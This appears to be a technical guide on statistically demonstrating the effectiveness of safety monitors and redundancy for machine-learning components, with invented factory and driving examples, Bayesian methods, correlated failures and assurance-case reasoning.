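### Using a test set more than once

A confidence bound is also valid only if the test results did not influence the safety measure being tested. If developers look at the 22 cases the monitor missed, adjust it until it flags them and repeat the test, the new result shows mainly that they fixed those 22 cases.

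A team can reuse a test set in a limited way if it plans for this. Suppose it allows itself 20 attempts and the developers learn only whether each version passed. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the attempts leaves 0.25% for each, and a 99% claim then requires 597 flagged failures instead of 299. If a developer sees which cases failed, no simple correction works, and the team needs fresh data for the final test.

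### Difficult and simulated cases

Ordinary operation produces few failures, so testers often look for them deliberately. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes a procedure for adding difficult cases to a test set, and judges the additions partly by whether measured performance drops. Performance dropped in both of its case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. This is a good way to discover weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in normal operation, because the testers chose the mix of cases.

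A team can correct for the mix if it knows how often each situation occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for a learned component, because it can hide poor performance in conditions such as heavy rain. They divide the operating domain into situations, estimate the failure rate in each and weight it by how often the situation occurs:

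overall rate = Σ (share of operation in situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

Here is an invented test in which the factory team deliberately stages difficult encounters.

| Situation | Share of operation | Encounters tested | Misses | Misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden behind pallets | 5% | 4,000 | 88 | 62 |
| At the loading gate, in glare | 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 72 |
| Everything else | 93% | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

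The detector misses 169 people in 10,000 encounters, or 16.9 per 1,000. Weighting each miss rate by its share of operation gives 0.05 × 22 + 0.02 × 20 + 0.93 × 0.5, or about 1.97 per 1,000, close to the usual 2. The team has also collected many more misses than the roughly 20 that ordinary operation would have produced in as many encounters.

The monitor's detection probability needs the same correction. The raw figure is 135 out of 169, or 80%. But ordinary situations account for about a quarter of the misses in operation, and the team has seen only one such miss. Depending on what share of the misses in ordinary situations the monitor would flag, the overall detection probability could be from 58% to 81%, even before allowing for chance in the other two rows. The required 62.5% lies within that range, so the test does not show that the monitor meets the requirement.

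The weights can be wrong too. If people are half hidden in 8% of encounters instead of 5%, and ordinary situations are rarer by the same amount, the miss rate rises from 1.97 to 2.61 per 1,000. Each situation must also be narrow enough for the failure rate within it to be roughly constant, which is the main assumption in *CUBICS*. A team that staged only the darkest corners of the loading gate would overstate the failure rate for the whole gate, even with the right weights.

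Software can also select individual inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* points to sampling methods that favour inputs the model is likely to get wrong and still produce unbiased estimates. For example, if the software is ten times as likely to pick an image with a low confidence score, each failure among those images counts for a tenth as much. Every image in the operating data must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out the model's confident errors.

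Weighting corrects how often a situation appears in a test, but not how realistic it is. If a simulator renders glare too weakly, the team will get the wrong failure rate for glare whatever weight it uses. The team has to reproduce some real encounters in the simulator and check whether the detector and monitor fail on the same ones as they did in reality.

### Prior knowledge and conservative Bayesian methods

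A team usually knows something about its system before the final test, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the results. The usual method requires a prior, a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Zhao and colleagues object that people often choose a convenient distribution with assumptions they cannot justify. If the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

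Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the required bound p. After n tests without a failure, this worst case places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p:

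confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the monitor, a "failure" is a model error that it doesn't flag. The claim is still 99% detection, so p is 0.01. If the ambitious goal is 99.9% detection, ε is 0.001.

| Prior confidence that the monitor flags at least 99.9% | Flagged failures needed for 95% confidence in 99% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

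With a prior confidence of 90%, the team needs 83 failures instead of the classical 299. The same formula cuts Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 69 million for an assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than required. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* finds that the method could make testing feasible if prior confidence is relatively high.

As the last row shows, an assessor who starts out confident enough needs no test at all, so the prior confidence needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar systems, developed in a similar way, turned out to be sound. This could work for a light sensor with a fixed threshold, but few teams will have a record that justifies 90% confidence in 99.9% detection for a learned monitor.

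A method that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest justified probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure. The worst-case prior for that probability differs from the worst-case prior for a bound on the failure rate, so a team that changes its claim has to redo the calculation.

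Salako and Zhao add doubt about whether the tests are independent. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every success increases confidence if the tests are independent, but if the assessor thinks failures might cluster, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though no test has failed. After millions of successes, even a system that met the 1-in-100,000 goal should have failed. The record begins to fit better with a worse system whose failures come in long bursts that the test happened to miss, or with a test that was too easy.

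The decline does not occur if the system might be perfect, but doubt about clustering still limits the confidence that testing can support. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the software has no faults and 10% confident that failures cluster. The guaranteed confidence then never exceeds about 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however long the failure-free test runs. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt about clustering to under 4%. Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned person detector has no faults. A few isolated failures can help in this case because they are evidence against failures coming only in bursts, although each one also increases the amount of testing needed.

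### Errors in the test data

All these methods assume that each recorded result is correct. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the statistical confidence in a result from the validity of the evidence behind it. A test on 40,000 images can produce a very narrow confidence interval and still be misleading if the labels are wrong or the images don't represent the operating domain.

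*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* uses Subjective Logic to combine opinions about a model with opinions about the evidence. In an invented example that applies Herd and Burton's formulas for this, a model passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, for a measured success rate of 99.5% against a target of 98%. A check of 1,000 labels finds three errors. The team also has some evidence that the data represent the operating domain.

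An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 when there are no observations and shrinks as observations accumulate. The method adds half of the uncertainty to the belief to get an expected success rate.

The opinion about the test results can be no more reliable than the data, so the method discounts it. It multiplies both belief and disbelief by the belief that the labels are correct (997/1,002) and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. It then does the same with the team's belief that the data are representative, which is 0.99. Each lower bound below is the lower end of a 95% interval.

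| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| And the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| And representativeness | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected rate stays above the 98% target, but the lower bound falls below it, so the team can no longer claim with 95% confidence that the model meets the target. By this calculation, 40,000 tests provide as much certainty as about 131 tests with perfect data, and testing more images of the same quality would add hardly any certainty.

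The warning is sound, but the size of the adjustment is open to dispute. Label errors can also make a model look worse than it is, because the test records a failure when the model is right and the label is wrong. An error rate of 0.3% means about 120 wrong labels among the 40,000. The true success rate would be 99.8% if all of them caused false failures and 99.2% if all of them hid real ones. Even with the 95% upper bound on the label error rate, which is about 0.8%, the worst case is 98.7% before sampling error. The team could resolve much of this uncertainty by rechecking the 200 failures and a random sample of the passes. The sample of passes matters more for safety, because an annotator and the detector may both have missed the same half-hidden person.

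The figure of 0.99 for representativeness is harder to interpret. If it means that the test leaves out 1% of operation, the success rate would be about 98.5% even if the model always failed there, so the lower bound of 96.3% is more pessimistic than this worst case. But if the figure is an expert's general impression, the test could just as well leave out 5%, and then the bound may be too optimistic. The expected rate also depends on the convention of counting half of the uncertainty as success. Counting none gives 98.0%, and counting all gives 99.5%.

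Herd and Burton's traffic sign example shows how sensitive the method is to such inputs. They measure how many combinations of conditions, such as rain at night on a wet road, the dataset covers. The lower bound on recall is 91% with 99% coverage, but only 70% with 90% coverage. But this measure counts every combination equally, however rare it is on the road. Herd and Burton acknowledge that the results quantify "subjective trust" and that further studies must establish how well the results match the actual statistical uncertainty.

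An effectiveness claim should therefore not present 96.3% as a confidence bound in the same sense as the factory's 0.72 per 1,000. The team can use the adjusted figure to compare doubts, and in this case the comparison shows that representativeness is the one to work on. The team can then replace the 0.99 with something it can check, such as the share of encounters in last month's operation that resemble no situation in the test.

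## Combining several measures into one estimate

A system's safety target is a single number, but the evidence that the system meets it usually consists of several, such as a failure rate from testing, a monitor's detection probability, an estimate of how often the system leaves its operating domain, and a label error rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues) shows how to combine these, using the example of a camera component that recognises stop signs.

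The car's operating domain is public roads in Germany, and a safety-related failure occurs when the component fails to detect a stop sign. If the component also flags its output as doubtful, the car can still respond, for example by slowing down, so the target covers only unflagged failures. These may occur for at most one in 500 stop signs (0.002), and the team must show this with a confidence of 0.9999. The team has a test set of 100,000 stop sign images.

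### The permitted failure rate, step by step

Let t be the upper confidence bound on the failure rate in the test. At each step, the team adds one piece of evidence and recalculates how high t may be.

1. **Testing alone.** If the car never leaves its domain and has no monitor, t may be as high as the target.
2. **Use outside the domain.** The car may cross into France or meet a redesigned sign. The team estimates that this applies to a share o = 0.0005 of stop signs. Nobody can test everything outside the domain, so the calculation assumes that the component always fails there.
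3. **A monitor.** In the test, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. The lower confidence bound is only about 0.30, so the monitor's credit is d = 0.30.
4. **A location check.** Half of the out-of-domain cases occur abroad, and the satellite position reveals 99% of those. The check therefore catches a share e = 0.495 of all out-of-domain cases.
5. **Label errors.** A share l = 0.001 of labels is wrong. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, so the true failure rate could be as high as t + l.

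The last column gives the approximate number of failures the team may observe in 100,000 images. The first entry follows the paper, and the others are calculated from the permitted rates.

| Evidence included | Condition | Permitted t | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | t ≤ 0.002 | 0.0020 | 148 |
| Use outside the domain | t(1 − o) + o ≤ 0.002 | 0.0015 | 106 |
| Monitor | t(1 − o − d) + o ≤ 0.002 | 0.0021 | 161 |
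| Location check | t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − e) ≤ 0.002 | 0.0025 | 192 |
| Label errors | (t + l)(1 − o − d) + o(1 − e) ≤ 0.002 | 0.0015 | 105 |

The final limit is stricter than the first, although the car now has two extra safety measures, because the first limit was based on testing alone and did not account for label errors or trips abroad. If the car had neither the monitor nor the location check, those two problems would reduce the permitted rate to only 0.0005, a third of what it is with both.

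### Checking the calculation

The example is inconsistent. The team scores the monitor on about 200 failures, but a test with 200 failures has an upper bound of about 0.0026, which is too high at every step. If the component failed less often, the monitor's score would be based on fewer failures, and the monitor would get less credit. If the monitor still flags 42.5% of them, the credit drops to about 0.24, and the team may observe only about 90 failures, not 105.

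The team can avoid part of this problem by counting unflagged failures directly, as in the factory test. The 115 unflagged failures give an upper bound of 0.0016 on the failure rate. Adding the out-of-domain cases that the location check misses raises this to 0.0019, which meets the target. The published formula gives 0.0021 for the same data, which is above the target. Once the team allows for label errors, the component misses the target by either method.

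The formula for the monitor also contains a small mistake. The second step already counts every out-of-domain case as a failure, so the monitor's credit should apply only to failures inside the domain. The detection term therefore needs the factor (1 − o), and the correct condition is:

t(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − e) ≤ 0.002

The published version understates the risk by t·o·d, or about 3 in 10 million, which changes the permitted rate at the third step only in the seventh decimal place. The difference would matter for a car that often left its domain and nearly always detected that it had. With o = 0.1 and e = 0.99, the permitted failure rate from the published formula would be 5% too high.

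The stated confidence also needs correcting because the error probabilities of separate bounds can add up, as in the factory test. The bounds on the failure rate and on the monitor's detection probability each have a confidence of 0.9999, so they hold jointly with a confidence of at least 0.9998. This is true even though both bounds come from the same images, because adding the error probabilities does not require independence. The team can restore the original confidence by calculating each bound at 0.99995, which is called the Bonferroni correction. This lowers the permitted number of failures at the fourth step only from about 192 to 188.

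A more serious gap is that the out-of-domain share has no statistical confidence. Kläs and colleagues derive it from fleet data, past rates of sign changes and expert judgement, and ask the experts to be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. Nobody can check whether an expert's 0.0005 is pessimistic enough for 0.9999. If the true share is 0.001, the final limit falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011, and at 0.0026 even a perfect test result would not be enough. The team could instead draw about 18,400 stop-sign encounters at random from the fleet's records. If all were inside the domain, they would support 0.0005 at the required confidence, but only for the period the records cover. In the paper, the estimated share rises with time, so the claim needs an expiry date.

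Label errors affect the monitor as well as the component. The last condition in the table multiplies the hidden failures by (1 − o − d), which assumes the monitor catches 30% of them. These failures are signs that both the annotators and the component overlooked, so the images are probably difficult, and the monitor may do worse on them. If it catches none, the final limit falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011. The test set contains only images that annotators labelled as stop signs, so the team also has to look for overlooked signs in the images it left out.

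Wrong labels can also make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose 50 of the 200 apparent failures are images without a stop sign, and the monitor flagged 45 of those 50. That means it flagged only 40 of the 150 real failures, and its credit falls from 0.30 to about 0.15.

### Why learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs get no credit

The team can include the location check in the numerical estimate because it can find out how often a satellite receiver gives the wrong country. Kläs and colleagues do not include learned detectors that compare new images with familiar ones. Measuring a detection probability requires a representative sample of what the detector should detect, and nobody has one for everything outside the operating domain. The team can measure how often the detector raises false alarms inside the domain and whether it performs better than another detector on a given dataset,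 but not what share of all out-of-domain inputs it will catch. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives a statistical bound on how often a monitor misjudges whether an input seen in operation lies inside a set of confirmed regions. But when inputs outside those regions are rare, a monitor can meet such a bound without ever raising an alarm. The paper leaves combining its separate guarantees to future work.

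A team can justify credit for conditions it can name and sample, such as fog of a given density. The runway tests produced detection rates for such conditions. The objection still holds for conditions nobody has thought of, and it is safest to claim no credit for them.

### When two monitors miss the same failures

If the team adds a second monitor, d becomes the share of failures that at least one monitor flags. This share depends on how often the monitors miss the same failures, as well as on their separate detection probabilities. Suppose each monitor misses 30% of failures. If their misses are independent, 9% of failures (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they always miss the same failures, 30% get past both, and the second monitor doesn't improve detection. If they never miss the same failure, none get past both.

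Limits of this kind are known as Fréchet bounds, and Srivastava (2026) uses them in *R-BED* for controls whose dependence is unknown. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that both extremes can occur for any number of components. A team that knows only the two miss rates therefore cannot justify a figure below 30%.

Monitors overlap when the same thing makes a failure hard for both to detect. If they share a camera, dirt on the lens affects both, and if they share training data, both may lack examples of people in dark workwear. The following invented example shows the effect of glare, assuming the monitors miss failures independently within each condition.

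| Condition | Share of failures | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 80% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Glare | 20% | 90% | 81% |
| All failures | 100% | 30% | 18% |

The two monitors jointly miss twice as many failures as would be expected from their overall miss rates. Almost all the joint misses happen in glare, so a third monitor that uses the same camera would probably add little. A laser scanner might help much more, even if its overall miss rate were higher.

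Overlapping failures increase risk only when the measures back each other up. If any single failure is enough to cause harm, overlap reduces the risk. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calculates both effects for two steps of a security agent, each with a failure rate of 5%. With the measured correlation, both steps fail together 6.7 times as often as they would if failures were independent, but the chance that at least one fails is 15% lower. The paper did not test a redundant system.

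### How much learned components overlap

Engineers have long tried to prevent shared failures by having separate teams write several versions of a program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's classic test of this idea. The independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Writing several versions was also expensive. Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, point out that machine learning can make it cheaper to produce different versions. A second version is still useful only if it fails on different inputs from the first.

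Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always coincide. The correlation was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for small photographs when both classifiers had the same training data, and fell to 0.58 and 0.65 when they had separate training data. Adding a layer to one network or changing how its weights were initialised made almost no difference.

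Different views of the same object helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks the same three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to 0.24. The errors were still far from independent. Each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, so with independent errors all five would be wrong on about 0.1%, but all five were wrong on about 3%. Training networks to make different mistakes also reduced the correlation, but pushing them strongly to differ made them much less accurate.

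A larger change to the type of model may help where an extra layer doesn't. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found that convolutional networks, which are designed for images, shared few errors with decision-tree methods, while two networks of the same type erred together much more often. Errors were more widely correlated among fine-tuned language models than among the image classifiers, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the language models' similar architectures.

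*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. If a developer replaces a misuse filter with a stronger one, the new filter's mistakes may therefore overlap more with the main model's, so the developer has to check again whether the filter catches what the model's own refusals miss.

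### Measuring joint misses

The direct way to measure overlap is to run both monitors on the same failures and count those that both miss. Here are invented results for 100 people the factory's detector missed.

| | Monitor B flags | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor A flags** | 52 | 18 |
| **Monitor A misses** | 18 | 12 |

Of the 100people the detector misses, each monitor also misses 30, and both miss 12. Monitor B catches 70% of all the detector's misses but only 60% of those that get past monitor A, so it adds 60% to the system. The upper 95% bound on the joint miss rate is about 19%. Multiplying the two monitors' own upper bounds of 38% would give 15%, which is too optimistic because it assumes the monitors fail independently. The bound would be 38% if we assumed that both monitors miss the same people, which is needlessly pessimistic.

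Overlap can also be small. If the runway monitors had been independent, their separate results imply that together they would have rejected 51% of the network's errors. They actually rejected 48%. Each monitor used different information. This result applies only to the original images, so the team would have to count again for images with fog or noise.

Direct counting works for these monitors because they miss failures fairly often. It becomes impractical for two channels that hardly ever fail. If each fails with a small probability p and their errors have a correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues show that both fail together with a probability of about:

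ρp + p²

If two independent channels each fail with probability p = 0.001, they fail together once in a million cases. With a correlation of only 0.01, they fail together about 11 times in a million. At that correlation, the joint failure rate can't fall below a hundredth of the single-channel rate, so testing the channels separately reduces the test data needed by a factor of at most 100. With the correlation of 0.24 from the digit experiment, the factor is about four.

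Demonstrating such a low correlation takes almost as much data as testing the complete system directly, so the separate tests save little. By the researchers' formula, showing that the correlation is low enough for a joint failure rate of one in a million takes about 2.7 million cases at 95% confidence, compared with about 3 million for a direct test.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for redundant hardware. It assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables all the channels at once. For two channels that rarely fail, β has almost the same effect as ρ in the formula above. The model makes the assumption about overlap explicit, but a team still has to find a value for β, and failures are usually too rare to estimate it from data.

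### BMW's redundant sensors

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver having to watch the road. The safety argument uses redundancy to reduce the amount of validation data needed. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two.

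The authors estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors fail:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The team would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, so redundancy reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

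The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If something blinds two of them in one of every 10,000 encounters, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate, but a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The encounters must also be representative. The result is an average estimate, not a confidence bound. Using the upper 95% bounds for the three sensors gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵, with a joint confidence of at least 85%.

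Werling and colleagues do not assume independence in their full method. They use different kinds of sensor and train each sensor's network on a separate dataset. They also look for conditions that affect several parts of the system. For example, radar and lidar can both be poor at separating a stationary object from the background, and rain shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery. They estimate failure rates separately for each scenario and include known common causes in a simulation of the whole car. This is the right way to treat the glare in the example above, but it works only for causes that somebody has identified.

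Different sensors also do not fully back each other up. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes cameras, lidars and radars as overlapping but not equivalent, each with its own weaknesses in certain light, weather and surroundings. If fog blinds the camera, a car that uses a two-out-of-three vote needs both remaining sensors to work.

In another of BMW's illustrative examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the target is for the car to fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of such encounters. Testing the whole car against this target would take about two million successful trials. With three independent sensors and the same estimation formula, about 2,450 trials without a miss would be enough. In the paper's example, the three sensors have 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 trials, but the paper prints their failure probabilities ten times too low.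 Combined, the printed values give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which appears to meet the target. The correct values give 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the target.

The system can meet that target only if any common cause that blinds two sensors occurs in fewer than one in two million encounters. A test of 2,450 trials can't show this, so the support has to come from the physics of the sensors, the separation of their training data and a search for shared causes. A claim that uses the smaller test should therefore include the highest rate of shared failures at which it still holds, so that an assessor can judge whether this support is strong enough.

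## Placing the claim in an assurance case and reviewing it

In an assurance case, an effectiveness claim connects a hazard to test evidence. The invented argument below is for the factory vehicle, whose hazard is continuing towards an undetected person at more than 0.3 metres per second. The team stages 50,000 encounters with dummies so that the vehicle can respond to alarms without endangering anyone. The detector misses 100 dummies, and the monitor and slowdown keep 76 of those misses from becoming hazardous.

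- **1. System claim.** Each vehicle in Hall 3 collides with a person at most once in ten years.
  - **1.1 Component target.** A rate of 0.75 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters is low enough for this.
    - *Evidence:* counts showing 20,000 encounters per vehicle per year; observations that people step aside in all but one case in 150; a hazard analysis showing that other causes of collision are negligible.
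  - **1.2 Effectiveness claim.** With the lights on, monitor 2.1 at threshold 0.5 and the automatic slowdown prevent at least 62.5% of detector 3.4's misses from becoming hazardous. At most 0.75 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters remain. The confidence is 95%.
    - **1.2.1 Metric.** A miss can injure someone only if the vehicle continues at more than 0.3 metres per second.
      - *Evidence:* impact tests of the bumper.
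    - **1.2.2 Test data.** The staged encounters resemble those in Hall 3, and nobody used them during development.
      - *Evidence:* a comparison with a month of recordings from the hall; the data access log.
    - **1.2.3 Result.** The measures prevent at least 66% of misses and leave at most 0.72 per 1,000 encounters.
      - *Evidence:* the test report, with each bound calculated at 97.5% so that both hold jointly at 95%.
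    - **1.2.4 Response after an alarm.** The slowdown begins within 0.2 seconds, including on an oily floor.
      - *Evidence:* timing logs and braking tests on the installed vehicle.
    - **1.2.5 Availability.** The monitor causes at most two needless slowdowns per operating hour.
      - *Evidence:* alarm counts from ordinary shifts.
    - **1.2.6 Assumptions.** The brakes and bumper work, and nobody has changed the configuration, workwear or hall layout.
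      - *Evidence:* maintenance records; a software lock on versions and settings; a weekly inspection of the hall.
  - **1.3 Outside the assumptions.** The vehicle does not move when the lights are off.
    - *Evidence:* the circuit diagram and test record of a relay that cuts the drive power.

A typical test report covers only item 1.2.3. If the dummies are easier to see than people, or if workers stop stepping aside, the system claim can be false even though every number in the report is correct.

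### What the team measured and what it wants to conclude

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of building such arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed it partly to counter confirmation bias, since people who write an assurance case want the system to pass. Each step should be deductive, meaning the sub-claims together guarantee the claim above them. This usually requires a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is valid. In the factory argument, claims 1.1 to 1.3 guarantee claim 1 only if the vehicle never operates outside Hall 3, so the team has to add that as a side-claim.

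The method also separates a measured claim, which describes the evidence, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with data on American bombers in the Second World War. The data covered only planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engines had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had few holes, rather than on the fuselage, where they had more.

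A factory team could make the same mistake by collecting its examples of missed people from the monitor's alarm log. The monitor would have flagged every one, because the log contains only cases it flagged. The measured claim, "the monitor flagged all 40 misses in the log", would be true, but it would not support the useful claim that the monitor flags most misses.

Imprecise wording can also hide a gap. "The system passed 1,000 tests" is true of almost any system tested for long enough. Bloomfield and Rushby replace it with a claim that the system passed the required number of tests in succession and that no other failures occurred. For the monitor, the corresponding claim would cover every test run, including those the team abandoned.

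### Counter-claims

A counter-claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater, is a recorded reason why part of the argument might be wrong. Some counter-claims undermine the support for a claim. For example, if the dummies in a test stand still but workers crouch and turn, the test doesn't show that the monitor works, though it may still work. Other counter-claims are evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of 30 hazardous misses in the last 10,000 encounters.

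The team investigates each counter-claim and records the outcome:

- If the counter-claim is right, the team changes the system or the argument. It might repeat part of the test with moving dummies.
- If it is wrong, the team keeps the refutation in the case, so that the next reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.
- If the team can neither confirm nor refute it, it can accept the doubt as a residual risk, but must show that the likelihood and consequences of being wrong are small enough.

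Until the team has dealt with a counter-claim, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so do all higher claims that depend on that claim. This keeps a serious doubt about the dummies from getting lost among dozens of satisfactory test results. Small residual risks also need a combined limit. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of unresolved warnings from a program that analyses source code, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

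Counting resolved counter-claims is a poor measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an interview study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, describes a notation in which 7|10 means that a team has resolved seven of ten counter-claims. The notation doesn't define how much confidence resolving each one adds. A team could move from 7|10 to 17|20 by inventing and resolving ten trivial counter-claims, without resolving the doubt about the dummies.

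Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team argue that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong counter-claim to succeed. For the factory vehicle, the team might spend a week looking for a place where the vehicle fails to slow down, which would probably test the argument harder than another review meeting.

### Whether the evidence can tell a good monitor from a bad one

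Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a monitor flags 90% of misses or 60%, and starts out thinking both equally likely. The supplier offers two pieces of evidence. In a demonstration, an engineer covers the camera lens and the monitor raises an alarm. In a test, the monitor flags ten out of ten independent misses. The probabilities for the demonstration are invented. Those for the test are 0.9¹⁰ if the monitor flags 90% of misses and 0.6¹⁰ if it flags 60%.

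| Evidence | Probability if the monitor flags 90% | Probability if it flags 60% | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in 90% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm with the lens covered | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Ten out of ten misses flagged | 35% | 0.6% | 58 | 98% |

The demonstration was almost certain to succeed, so its success provides almost no evidence. A good monitor would flag all ten misses only about one time in three, but passing that test is strong evidence because a poor monitor would hardly ever pass it.

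The likelihood ratio depends on how well the monitor is assumed to perform if the claim is false. If the alternative is a monitor that flags 80% of misses, the ratio for the ten successes falls from 58 to 3.2, and the assessor's confidence reaches only 76%. An assessor therefore has to say how bad the monitor might plausibly be. A confidence bound doesn't require this choice because it covers every value below the claimed one.

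Confidence can be high after a test even if the test contributed little to it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which a program passes its tests with a probability of 98.53% if it is correct and 33.07% if it isn't. After it passes, the probability that it is correct is 99.49%. But the example's assumptions already imply a probability of about 98.5% before testing, and the likelihood ratio for passing is only about 3.

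The weak point in Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. When they add a check that the program's specification is clear enough to derive reliable tests from, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls to 13.33% and a correct program's rises to 99.45%. A correct program is then about 7.5 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. They say they made up the input probabilities, so only the pattern matters. For a learned component, the labels usually serve as the oracle, and checking them can strengthen the case more than running another thousand tests against the same labels.

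### What AMLAS requires at verification and deployment

Assurance 2.0 does not specify which evidence a learned component needs. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) specifies much of it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and part of the argument, and AMLAS provides a template for that part in Goal Structuring Notation.

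During verification, the team has to show that the model meets its safety requirements on data the developers have not used. The team must justify the choice of data and show that the test platform represents the one used in operation. If it also uses mathematical proof, it must show that the proven property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the mathematical model matches the real network and its environment.

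The verification data should be realistic but challenging, and may contain more difficult cases than ordinary operation does. A failure rate measured on such data needs the same weighting as the one in the earlier test with pallets and glare.

AMLAS also requires the team to justify how it translates system requirements into model metrics. Paterson and colleagues' example adds two requirements to the earlier one of detecting stop signs in 95% of frames. The car must keep false reports of a sign to fewer than 1% of frames and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues translate all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds only 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90 at a single overlap threshold, although it fails the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must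 show that the required score is sufficient, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

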